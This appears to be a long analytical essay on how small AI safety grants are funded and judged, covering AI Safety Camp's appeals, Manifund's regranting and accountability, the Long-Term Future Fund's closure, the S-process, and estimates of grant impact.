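Bushnaq thought the pattern began before the first edition, when most people told the organisers that training programmes for AI safety were unnecessary. In his account, the usual funders had stayed sceptical ever since, for various reasons, and he concluded that they had been "wrong in the same direction over and over". This overstates their opposition, since the Long-Term Future Fund gave the camp $85,000 in 2021 and Habryka approved of its earlier grants. Habryka also changed his mind because of what he saw when he looked at the research leads, so at least one important doubt was formed independently.

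Donors could have corrected for copying by asking some of the hundreds of people who had taken part in the camp. But few former participants could replace a foundation's funding. Of the fourteen who commented on the 2025 appeal, seven are listed as giving $50 to $200 each, $750 in total. Bushnaq gave $5,500. When a reader of the 2024 post asked whether former participants could fund the camp themselves, Linsefors said the organisers had already asked them and received some donations.

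### The $300,000 goal and the warnings of closure

The $300,000 goal probably made the second appeal look less successful than it was. Someone who saw $8,000 raised toward $300,000 could easily have thought that another $100 wouldn't matter, even though the camp needed only $7,000 more to reach its minimum. About $230,000 of the goal was for stipends, which even some supporters weren't sure the camp needed. Tristan Williams, a former research lead who gave $100, thought it was reasonable to doubt the stipends but obvious that donors should pay the organisers.

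The fundraising experiments described earlier don't clearly show how high goals affect giving. The two largest donors to the camp's second appeal evidently paid attention to the steps below $300,000, since they stopped at exactly $40,000. The camp cut its goal to $90,000 for the twelfth edition and still received only five gifts, but by then it had a large grant, so small donors had less reason to think it needed them.

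A warning of closure can work well the first time, because donors see that their money could decide whether a project continues. After the January 2024 warning, the first appeal went from $7,000 in pledges to a payout of $48,257. A year later, Ellen again wrote that the programme couldn't continue without private donors. Both warnings seem to have been honest, since Ellen and Linsefors had already worked unpaid. But each time the programme survives, donors have more reason to expect someone else to rescue it next time.

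A warning also draws attention to the funders who have said no. Kwa responded to the 2024 post by asking why they had declined, and Chen and Jason asked much the same question a year later. The organisers could have answered it in advance by including Habryka's criticism and their reply in the appeal. The page for the first appeal briefly mentioned the evaluator's lack of interest, but the fuller explanations for the second came only in the comments.

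### Less money for everyone

The camp's funding troubles coincided with a shortage across the field, so it is hard to know why funders refused. Linsefors pointed out that Habryka stopped favouring grants to the camp at about the same time as AI safety funding dropped sharply. Lightcone Infrastructure was short of money too, though she saw no decline in its work. A fund that can afford only thirty of the fifty projects it used to support must drop twenty, even if none has got worse. Without similar programmes for comparison, the camp's experience can't show how much of its shortfall came from scarce money, a decline in quality, its politics or funders repeating others' doubts.

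The 2025 grant doesn't settle the matter, because several things had changed at once. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million that year but recommended $34 million. It also used three groups of evaluators. The six evaluators in the main group and the three in a group focused on fairness directed nothing to the camp. The whole $200,000 came from the group focused on freedom, which had expected to recommend at most $4 million but recommended $14 million.

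One of that group's three members was the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose praise for the camp appears at the top of Ellen's appeals. Another was Nell Watson, who had run projects there and given $200 to the 2025 appeal. The third is anonymous. The fund doesn't publish individual evaluators' choices, so the recommendation may have come mainly from the anonymous member. But if it came mainly from Mowshowitz or Watson, a donor who already knew their views would have learned little from the grant.

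The organisers told donors that the matching offer showed the fund's confidence in the camp. That was partly true, but the fund had rated applicants more favourably if they agreed to take some of their money as matching. The organisers were more careful about unclaimed money, explaining that the fund would hold it for a while and then spend it elsewhere.

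## Who answers for the money after it is given?

A researcher who gets money through Manifund answers to Manifund, not to the donors. The gifts belong to the charity, so only Manifund can ask for a report or demand repayment. Donors who feel misled can object in public or stop giving. Donors to a pooled fund also depend on managers who may leave, as the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund did in 2026.

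### What Manifund checks

During EA Community Choice, a donor asked how much Manifund verifies about applicants, such as a claim to be a lawyer with a Yale degree. Manifund said it could miss a false claim like that, though this was less likely for a large grant. Its staff read each proposal to see whether the project counts as charitable, then look the applicant up online. They don't try to judge how much good the project will do. For grants of $10,000 or more, the donors or regrantors usually give staff extra confidence that the project is genuine.

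Manifund also relies on readers to spot problems. By then it had paused two of about 160 grants because other people raised concerns.

How much money Manifund can reclaim depends on what went wrong. Its agreement for Seer, the interpretability library, lets it demand all the money back if the recipient misuses the money or provides materially misleading information. If the recipient makes poor progress, Manifund can reclaim only what is unspent. For example, if a researcher received $20,000 on these terms, spent $12,000 on living costs and made poor progress, Manifund could recover at most $8,000. If she had invented her qualifications, it could ask for the full $20,000, though she might no longer have it.

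Recipients must also make the results of funded research public, following reasonable procedures set by Manifund. That requirement is hard to enforce against someone who never writes anything up. Reading reports also takes time. If all 144 grants from 2025 had run for a year and Manifund had asked for every report it was entitled to, its two or so full-time staff would have had 288 reports to read.

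### Conflicts of interest

Regrantors often fund people they know, because that knowledge lets them decide quickly. A committee can handle this conflict of interest by asking a member to sit out a vote. At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers noted possible conflicts in a shared spreadsheet, and the others decided whether the manager concerned should withdraw. In 2020, the fund published *Request for Feedback*, which invited public comment on a draft policy covering more kinds of conflict than the general policy of its host, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

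EA Funds' guidance treats romance, close friendship, close work relationships and living together as potential conflicts of interest, but it warns that the rules shouldn't stop people from sharing what they know about an applicant. For example, a manager who has worked with an applicant may be the only one who knows that the person doesn't finish projects.

If a regrantor with a conflict of interest stepped aside, nobody would be left to decide on the grant, so Manifund relies on disclosure and its own approval, as it did with Neel Nanda's grant to two researchers he had taught. This works less well when the conflict involves Manifund itself, as it did in 2023, when Austin Chen and his wife, Rachel Weinberg, each had a regranting budget. Manifund told critics that its main donor had known about this in advance. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said she had been reluctant, but thought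 that making grants had helped her improve the site. One commenter on Manifund's launch post argued that the anonymous donor was the person entitled to object. That argument is fair when one donor supplies most of the money, but it wouldn't be enough for a fund with hundreds of donors.

A more serious dispute came in September 2026, when *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Ellison, 2026) announced that Ellison had been working there since July. Ellison used to run Alameda Research, the trading firm tied to FTX. She pleaded guilty to fraud in 2022, cooperated with prosecutors and began a two-year prison sentence in November 2024, according to The Block's *Former Alameda CEO Caroline Ellison joins nonprofit charity Manifund* (2026). She was released in January 2026. Chen wrote that he believed in redemption, and that Ellison had admitted her faults and worked to make FTX's creditors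 whole. Ellison apologised again for what she had done.

For the first two months, Ellison published research and helped Manifund's users under the name "Carol", although Manifund tells visitors that everything about it is public, including its finances and meeting notes. During those months, donors couldn't know that someone with a fraud conviction had joined the charity's staff. Many would want to know that, whatever they thought of giving her a second chance.

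FTX is also suing Manifund. Protos' *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* reports that FTX sued Manifold Markets, the prediction-market company, for $508,000 in 2024 and added Manifund to the suit in July 2025. FTX now seeks at least $1,508,000, and the case is unresolved. The extra $1 million matches an FTX Future Fund investment in Manifold Markets, so Manifund's share of the claim may be much smaller. In 2023, Chen acknowledged that the ethical questions around FTX's money were "somewhat thorny". He said Manifund had spent about $120,000 of its original FTX grant and intended to pay for regrants from other sources.

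### Complaints about Act I

Readers raised two problems with ampdot's appeal for Act I, a chat server where people and AI models talked together. The first was about credentials. MATS objected to the word "alum" and thought that "shadow participation" in its 2023 programme implied more involvement than it was comfortable with. An organiser contacted Chen, who passed the message on. Ampdot changed both descriptions and apologised for any confusion, and Chen posted a note explaining the correction. Readers had caught a problem that Manifund's staff had missed, but only after most of the supporters who commented on the appeal had already done so.

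The second complaint, made by a pseudonymous commenter in late 2024, concerned ACT, a cryptocurrency token named after the project. The commenter alleged that ampdot had received 40 million tokens as a donation, had sold more than $240,000 worth despite other holders' objections, and still held over $1 million worth. Later, the commenter put total sales at more than $1 million and accused ampdot of manipulating the market by promising to stop selling and then selling more. The commenter wanted Manifund to shut down the appeal and return the money to donors. These are one person's allegations, and Manifund did not uphold them.

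Chen replied that Manifund had little expertise in such tokens. After a quick look, he thought ampdot had done nothing unusual for the cryptocurrency world, and he saw no reason for Manifund to act. He suggested taking any concerns to the authorities and said Manifund was not the place for complaints about token prices.

Ampdot didn't respond to the complaints on the page. According to Solana Compass' *Act I : The AI Prophecy*, ampdot wrote elsewhere that they had never been "comfortable with the ACT currency" and said its promoters were using the project's branding without permission. Ampdot asked the promoters to rename the currency and later sold their entire holding.

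The commenter had also asked for something more modest, a note telling donors about the other income. Chen's reply dealt with whether ampdot had behaved badly, which is a separate issue. Donors may want to know about new income even if it is proper, because it affects how much difference their own gifts make. If the commenter's lowest figure is right, token sales had already brought in more than four times the roughly $53,000 that donors gave to Act I through Manifund.

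The appeal said that ampdot wasn't receiving any other funding for the project. That was probably true in August 2024, before the token existed, but the sentence was still there more than two years later. People who gave in August have little reason to complain, since they were helping someone who had a $3,000 credit card bill keep a server running. Someone who read the same sentence in November could have been misled. The appeal asked for ampdot's living costs, so personal income was relevant even if the tokens were ampdot's personal property and not project income.

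A platform could prevent most of this by dating every statement about other funding and asking recipients to update it before each payout. If a project's finances had changed a lot, donors whose money was still on the site could choose another project. Manifund's form now asks applicants how much they have raised in the past 12 months, and from whom, but the recipient of the Seer grant left that question blank, and an answer given at the start can't cover later income. AI Safety Camp did better in its third appeal, when it told donors about its new grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

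### When one enthusiast is enough

Funders can sometimes get their money back, but the harm from a project may be permanent. For example, an AI safety study might reveal a technique that makes models easier to misuse. Even if nine out of ten funders think such a study is too dangerous, the tenth can still pay for it.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains how this can happen even if everyone means well and judges carefully. People's estimates of a project's value differ by chance, and the person with the highest estimate is the one who acts. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that one of them has badly overestimated the project.

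In the model, each person sees the project's true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it is positive. The chance that all four people in a group correctly see the project as harmful is 0.84⁴, or about 50%, so there is about an even chance that at least one of them will go ahead.

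We can use the same assumptions to compare ways for four people to make a decision. The good project in this table has a true value of +1.

| Rule | Chance of funding the harmful project | Chance of funding the good project |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one person can fund it | 50% | 99.9% |
| They average their estimates | 2% | 98% |
| Any one person can veto it | 0.1% | 50% |

Averaging does well because individual errors partly cancel out. The Long-Term Future Fund scored applications in roughly this way, although at one time any manager could also veto a grant. Bostrom and colleagues point out that vetoes cause the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides. Regranting resembles the first row. If all 13 of Manifund's regrantors in 2025 had considered the harmful project, there would have been an 89% chance that at least one would want to fund it. The real risk is lower,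 since most regrantors never look at the same project and many share the same views.

People who can act alone can guard against the unilateralist's curse by asking what it would mean if nobody else wanted to act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious they should be when good and bad projects are equally common and most are only slightly good or bad. Someone deciding alone should act on any positive estimate of a project's value. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. A regrantor who knows that several colleagues have passed on a project should therefore want unusually strong evidence before funding it, or at least ask them why they passed.

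A minimum funding requirement also helps, though it has another purpose. If a project needs $20,000 and its supporters have $500 each, 40 people have to want it. A regrantor with $100,000 could fund it alone. Manifund doesn't let donors veto their regrantors' grants, because it thinks the extra coordination would take a lot of effort without making the grants much better. The main formal safeguards are Manifund's own veto and public comments. Publishing a proposal can cause harm if it contains dangerous information, and Manifund sends projects unsuitable for publication to other funders.

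Caution can also stop good projects, because many of them look odd to most people at first. Manifund's regranting exists partly to fund those, and a project that turns out to be useless wastes only the money. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has usually been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice. A comment on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* suggests that the danger depends on the field and the type of project. One enthusiastic regrantor should be enough to fund a conference poster, but a second opinion is worth the delay for research that could help people misuse AI.

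Act I shows how little information donors may have when they make this judgement. Ampdot's appeal stated that direct harm was unlikely because models as capable as GPT-4 had been available for a long time. Ampdot also avoided giving catchy names to findings that could be misused, so that the findings would spread less easily. That may have been enough for a chat server, but donors had no independent assessment of the risk.

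### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund had a committee to provide second opinions. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000, according to EA Funds. It closed in August 2026 after its managers decided to step back.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons and stressed that other managers might see things differently. In 2017 few other funders made grants in AI safety, but by 2026 several had large programmes. The fund wanted managers who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it paid for, so they worked part-time, but handling hundreds of small applications suits full-time staff better. The managers also had other projects they thought would do more good. One manager, Oliver Habryka, had just started a new funding platform, Lightcone Commons.

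The law was another reason. The fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which had to answer for the fund's grants. Parikh was often most excited about grants that were legally awkward for a charity, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to policy and advocacy. Some could also have damaged CEA's reputation. Such grants took up a disproportionate amount of staff time, and Parikh had begun to avoid considering them. Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

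The managers decided not to hand the fund to a new team under the fund's well-known name, because donors had trusted particular people and the new team would have inherited a reputation it hadn't earned. This was more honest, but it left the new team to raise money without a track record.

Up to three-quarters of the money that donors had already given stayed under the old managers' control, mainly for the first round of Lightcone Commons. The rest went to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched as a partial replacement. The new fund's seed grant was about $1 million, which suggests that the old fund's total balance was roughly $4 million. Lightcone Commons expected about $2 million of that.

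Habryka was in an awkward position because he helped manage the closing fund and had founded a platform receiving its money. Lightcone normally charges 5% on grants, which would have been $100,000 on $2 million, but waived the fee to avoid the appearance of a conflict. The platform still benefited from having more money in its first round. Donors also benefited, because the people they had originally trusted would help choose the grants.

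### How the S-process divides the money

Lightcone Commons uses a version of the S-process, like Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund before it. The "S" stands for simulation, because funders can see where their money would go if they chose different evaluators. The system allocates money by giving each evaluator a turn (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

Suppose a funder gives two evaluators, Maya and Leo, $30,000 each. They are considering a research study, a training course and a film. Each evaluator scores the value of giving each project its first, second and third $10,000.

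| Project | Maya's scores | Leo's scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Study | 10, 7, 3 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Course | 8, 5, 2 | 9, 6, 3 |
| Film | 1, 0, 0 | 8, 5, 2 |

Maya goes first and gives $10,000 to the study. Leo gives $10,000 to the course. Maya scores a second $10,000 at 5 for the course and 7 for the study, so she gives to the study again. Leo then gives $10,000 to the film, Maya gives $10,000 to the course, and Leo gives another $10,000 to the film. Each project ends up with $20,000.

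If Maya and Leo had chosen separately, the course would have received $30,000 and the film only $10,000. Neither of them thinks the course's third $10,000 is worth much. Taking turns moves that money to the film, where Leo thinks it will do more good.

As with Lightspeed Grants, an evaluator can gain by hiding a preference. If Maya pretended that the course was worthless, Leo would pay for all $20,000 of it, and she could give the study another $10,000. The total value would rise from 31 to 34 by her scores but fall from 34 to 30 by Leo's. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four rounds at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, thinks people can game the system to some extent, but not without making it obvious. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can see each other's priorities by default.

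Lightcone Commons also splits the cost when two funders want to support the same project, in proportion to their budgets. If one funder has $2 million, another has $1 million and both want the project to get $90,000, they pay $60,000 and $30,000. Funders have two months to pay what they commit, and Lightcone bars those who miss the deadline from future rounds.

The S-process doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse. Maya gave the film almost no value, but it still received $20,000. If she thought it was harmful, she could try to persuade Leo or the funder, but she couldn't block the grant. Habryka deliberately left out a veto, hoping that people who strongly disagreed could still share costs where they agreed.

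Responsibility for a grant can also be harder to trace when a group recommends it than when one regrantor does. Manifund argues that regrantors who decide alone are directly responsible for the quality of their grants. By contrast, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists amounts for three groups of evaluators and for a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's scores. The fund recommended $90,000 for Manifund itself, all from the main group of six. That group included Scott Alexander, who had worked with Manifund on his own grants programme. The published figures can't show whether he had any part in the decision, and nothing suggests that he acted improperly.

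Evaluators are also short of time. In 2026, Mowshowitz and the other evaluators had more than 200 applications to consider and were expected to spend about 30 hours on them, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times as long as expected. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators stick to subjects they know and pays them 2% of the money they direct. They can earn more by persuading funders to trust them, which rewards a good reputation but could also discourage unpopular choices.

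Small donors can't easily use Lightcone Commons. It asks for funders who are reasonably likely to give at least $50,000 in a round, and much of the information these funders read about applicants is confidential. It expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the biggest funders.

### Starting again with a new fund

The Transformative AI Fund accepts donations of any size. Its full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, and Parikh is an adviser. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the fund usually makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 to people starting something new. It is still part of CEA, so it could run into the same legal difficulties as the old fund, though CEA is trying to make unusual grants easier to process.

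The new fund promises to list most grants publicly and to publish quarterly reports, the first by the end of 2026. Grants that need privacy will appear only in the totals. EA Funds asks donors to judge the fund by these reports, but that could take years. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a lot, so a string of failures could mean poor judgement or just bad luck.

Giving What We Can, which assesses funds for donors, decided it could no longer rely on its evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund because the new Transformative AI Fund had a different team and scope. It plans to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once there are grants to examine.

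The other fund Giving What We Can relied on for this area, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, is also closing, despite having about two thousand donors. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026, but only one was ready, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Donors can still give to the Transformative AI Fund through Giving What We Can's website, but without its recommendation. Giving What We Can will hold at least part of any donation made since October to its own Risks and Resilience Fund until the 2027 evaluations are finished.

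## What have small early grants achieved, and what can they add beside much larger funders?

A few small early grants have helped start organisations and build research tools that others now rely on. Nobody knows how often this happens, because funders mostly publicise their successes and seldom follow up on the rest.

In 2026, Manifund listed its regrantors' best results as part of its appeal for the next year's funding. The regrantors had given away about $5.2 million by then. Manifund had asked the AI model Claude to rank the regrants in hindsight, then chose the top five and the eighth for its list. One of the six entries combines two grants.

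| Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Timaeus, for research on how neural networks develop | August 2023 | $143,000 |
| Rob Long, for research on AI consciousness | October 2023 | $7,200 |
| Neuronpedia, for an interpretability website | July 2023 | $2,500 |
| Joseph Bloom, for interpretability research | July 2023 | $25,000 |
| WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models | January 2024 | $190,000 |
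| ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast | September 2023 to August 2024 | $38,000 |
| Apollo Research, for testing models for deception | August to December 2023 | $335,000 |

The grants total $741,000, about 14% of the money, and went to 7 of the roughly 200 projects that regrantors had funded.

Long's grant was one of the smallest. Joel Becker paid for five weeks of research so that Long didn't have to spend them applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.

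Neuronpedia began as an idea for a game and became open-source software that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study their models. Bloom had been working independently for six months when the grant paid for six more. In that time Bloom released SAE Lens, a widely used library for work with sparse autoencoders. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. The WMDP grant paid for consultants, who helped write about 3,600 questions. Manifund calls WMDP the standard test for methods that try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. These three grants, which total $217,500, are the most convincing successes on the list because other researchers use what the money paid for.

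Apollo received 45% of the money on the list, but it is the weakest example because, as Manifund admits, it had already raised $2 million elsewhere.

### How Manifund values its grant to Timaeus

Manifund claims that its first grant to Timaeus was worth more than everything its regrantors have given away. Timaeus studies developmental interpretability, or how structure forms inside a neural network during training. After Manifund's regrantors gave it $143,000, it received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in late 2023 and $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

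Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what the regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits it with $32 million, or 20%, of Resolution's grant, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million.

This works only if donors would have received the same share of Timaeus for their money each year. If they had bought a quarter of it for $599,700 in 2023, the whole would have been worth $2.4 million. If a quarter cost $32 million in 2026, the whole would be worth $128 million, again about 53 times as much.

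But early investors own a smaller part of a company each time it sells new shares, and Manifund makes no deduction for this. If Timaeus had sold a quarter of itself to new funders in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the first investors would have kept only 42% of their original share, and their $143,000 would be worth $3.2 million.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs.

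| Assumption | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---:|
| Manifund's assumptions | $7.6 million |
| Only the $108 million base grant counts | $5.15 million |
| Timaeus gets credit for 10% of Resolution | $3.8 million |
| Timaeus gets credit for four-sevenths of Resolution | $21.8 million |
| New funders take a quarter each year | $3.2 million |
| Only the base grant counts, and new funders take a quarter each year | $2.2 million |

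Four of the seven founding team members came from Timaeus, according to Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation*, so giving Timaeus 20% of the credit looks cautious if each founder counts equally. But Coefficient Giving described the grant as support for an organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK's AI Security Institute. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit, the regrant is worth less than the $5.2 million that Manifund has regranted, even if the other assumptions hold.

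The regrant grew at least fifteenfold in every row of the table, so if later funding is the right measure, Manifund could be far too optimistic and still have made an excellent investment. But the calculation does little to support its title's claim that timing matters more than the choice of recipient. Manifund counts all the money from 2023 as a single round, so a dollar given that autumn gets the same return as one given in August. By the same method, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $455,000 would be worth $24 million.

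### Does later funding show that a grant worked?

A startup's value depends on the profits investors expect, and investors lose money if they are wrong. Coefficient Giving's $160 million is the cost of research Resolution has yet to do. Some of it will pay for computing and for salaries well above what charities and universities normally offer. If Resolution could do the same research for half the money, the early grant would look half as successful by Manifund's method.

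Resolution says that all its research bets could fail. The grant is still good evidence that a well-informed funder, Coefficient Giving, thinks highly of the people involved. But Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2024, so an organisation that hadn't improved at all could attract much larger grants.

Later funding is even weaker evidence when it comes from the same programme. Peters reports in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that two Manifund grants paid for a move into AI safety and led to the founding of Lyptus Research. Lyptus then raised $150,000 on Manifund, all from regrantors. Peters did start an organisation, but the $150,000 doesn't show that anyone outside the programme agreed with the original decision to fund Peters.

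Timaeus's first grant funded six months of work to find out whether developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. Richardson, who reviewed the grant for Manifund in 2025, thought it was and pointed to numerous papers, but admitted to having only a shallow understanding of the subject.

The results of a second appeal, Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, were more mixed. Timaeus asked for $670,000 to extend its work and received $80,680. Its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports on the four projects it had proposed. One, on why training favours simple solutions and how that might produce deceptive models, led to a position paper and contributed to a paper at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Another, on new safety tests, remained unpublished, though some of its ideas went into a paper that the UK's AI Security Institute funded.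 Timaeus never built its planned detector for hidden triggers in models, but other researchers did something similar. Timaeus also didn't do the fourth project, which was on a way of getting round models' safety training.

That is a reasonable return on 12% of the requested budget. The report came more than a year after the work ended, so donors had little information until then. But the report is more useful than the 53-fold figure, because readers can check which papers exist and see what didn't work.

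Manifund has its own reasons for publishing the larger figure. In *What happened to impact markets*, it acknowledges that its small trials of tradable impact certificates "didn't pan out" and says it will instead use imaginary money to show how such a market might value grants. It hopes donors will come to trust its calculations. To earn that trust, it would have to apply the same method to its other grants, including the failures, and to other funders' grants.

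### What would have happened without the first grant?

Timaeus would probably have found money without Manifund. It had already applied to Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to its original Manifund proposal. Richardson thought the later funding was likely but not guaranteed without Manifund, and that the regrants let Timaeus start several months sooner. Co-founder Jesse Hoogland agreed about the earlier start, but was also "pretty sure" that the public support had played a significant part in winning later grants.

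If there was a 10% chance that Timaeus would have collapsed without the regrants, Manifund could claim credit for a tenth of the $7.6 million, or $760,000, plus whatever the extra months were worth. This is still five times what the regrantors gave, but it no longer covers the cost of the whole programme. With the least favourable figures in the table, a tenth comes to $220,000.

Manifund puts a high value on saving a few months because AI is advancing quickly and safety work delayed by that long could come too late. That's plausible, but the time saved matters only if Timaeus's research turns out to be useful.

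The four regrantors who supported Timaeus didn't all decide independently. Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland, gave first, and Manifund says that Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money because of Hubinger's endorsement. Hubinger's private knowledge may have made this an unusually good bet, but the number of supporters is little extra evidence that it was.

Success stories can also become oversimplified over time. In 2026 Manifund wrote that Neel Nanda's grant for Arb's overview of AI safety research had led Coefficient Giving to "fund the rest". In Richardson's earlier account, the foundation gave $5,000, the smallest part, after $9,000 from Nanda and Kidd and $12,000 from other donors. Nanda was less convinced than Richardson that the grant had been particularly good.

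The case that the grant made a difference seems stronger for Long, who had no salary for those five weeks and was unsure whether to even ask AI labs for a desk and access to their models. Somebody else might have paid the $7,200, but no other funder had offered.

### Grants that achieved little

Manifund has published one list of regrants it had doubts about. The three grants, totaling $550,000, went to Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and SaferAI, and none funded a project that failed. Richardson objected that the recipients had other sources of money or weren't ready for more. Richardson also worried that Epoch's new test might help companies build more powerful AI, which would be worse than achieving nothing.

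Critics have examined the Long-Term Future Fund more closely. *Review of past grants* discusses a $100,000 grant the fund made to Lone Pine Games in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no sign of the game. The fund's main evaluator for the grant called it bad in retrospect and probably wouldn't make it again, but said that backing a new venture usually ends this way. Another reply from the fund said the developer seemed to have put in the promised hours.

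The reviewer claimed to have found many similar cases, including independent researchers with no published papers. One well-chosen example can't show how common such cases are, and neither can Manifund's six successes. Readers could find only one outside evaluation of the fund's grants, which covered about two dozen of them. One reader suggested spending 2% of the grant money on such evaluations. For Manifund's regrants so far, that would be about $104,000, enough to pay someone for several months.

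Scott Alexander's grants programme shows what fuller reporting could look like, though few of its projects concern AI. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* goes through the recipients in order, whether or not they succeeded, so readers can count those who hadn't sent an update (six of the first 24). One researcher found the work harder than expected and returned the money. Another team set out to improve drug trials and ended up working on AI safety. Alexander also admits that he can't always tell whether a grant did any good, even when it led to a finished paper.

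Small grants can be worthwhile even if most of them fail. If one grant in twenty produces something worth forty times its cost, the twenty together are worth twice what they cost, even if the other nineteen produce nothing. But a funder making this argument has to count all twenty grants and needs evidence for the value of the one that succeeded.

### What AI Safety Camp spends per new researcher

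Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates that the camp spends $12,000 to $30,000 for each person who becomes an AI safety researcher and otherwise wouldn't have.

Sam Holton of Arb looked up all 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, which ran online. Twenty-one published work on AI for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Holton then removed people with earlier research experience in related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

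From this, Arb estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers because of the camp. A camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, so combining the low and high figures gives four possible costs per new researcher.

| Cost of the camp | 5 new researchers | 10 new researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

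Arb calculated its main range by pairing the cheap camp with the lower success rate and the expensive camp with the higher one. That makes sense if extra spending helps more people become researchers, but the assessment has no evidence that it does. The full range is $6,000 to $60,000.

Someone who publishes after a training programme might have done so anyway. Arb also surveyed former participants, and 4 of the 24 who answered said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for none of the 225 who didn't answer, the rate would be only 1.6%, and each new researcher would cost about $37,500 to $187,500. Arb considered this too pessimistic, and it probably is, since the camp may also have led some of those 225 to change careers.

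The camp's organisers commissioned the study and commented on it before publication. Arb's two directors are former participants, and one of them, Gavin Leech, appears in the study as a typical researcher the camp produced. Arb disclosed all this and said that Holton had investigated independently. The study covers editions from before the format change that worried Oliver Habryka, which is a bigger problem for recent donors than Arb's ties to the camp.

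Arb compared the camp's costs with roughly $53,000 for a year of training on a Long-Term Future Fund grant and $80,000 for a year of an existing researcher's work. The camp looks cheap on those figures, but Arb didn't try to measure how good the new researchers were, and they still need salaries afterwards. If universities or companies pay those salaries, the field gains at little cost to AI safety donors. If the same few donors have to pay, the new researchers may take money from more experienced ones.

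In the discussion of the study, one of its authors estimated how much research the camp might produce. If each new researcher cost $30,000 and worked for ten years, $1 million would produce 333 years of research. Giving less weight to later years and counting only half the recruits as scientists cut this to about 75 years. A three-year delay before they started would halve it again. The camp could still be good value, but whether it is depends more on these assumptions than on the number of people who changed careers.

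### How much new money may be coming

The shortage of money that shaped many of these grants may soon end. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to an Associated Press story published by KSL. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a fund for public benefit. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching scheme, and that the company once donated three shares for every share that some early staff donated. OpenAI's foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $130 billion in October.

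The money could go to global health, animal welfare, workers who lose their jobs to AI or many other causes, so none of this is a forecast of spending on AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that wealth from the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $370 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to it in 2025.

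Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the shares could lose value before then. The historian Benjamin Soskis warned that few technology executives have given away nearly all they promised. Small charities would be unwise to rely on these pledges to hire people in December.

### Is a gift worth more before the money arrives?

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, argued in late 2025 that donors should give sooner if they expect much more money to go to the same charities the following year. He reasoned that a dollar does more good before the new money arrives and funds the best opportunities. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the argument, which Kaufman planned to follow himself.

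EA Funds adds that large donors will need organisations to give to. A charity can't spend $5 million well until it has staff and a plan, and somebody has to fund the first attempt. EA Funds says a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. It was raising money for early grants when it wrote this. But Coefficient Giving, which wasn't asking for donations, also thinks organisations can do more with money today than in two years, because hiring and planning take time.

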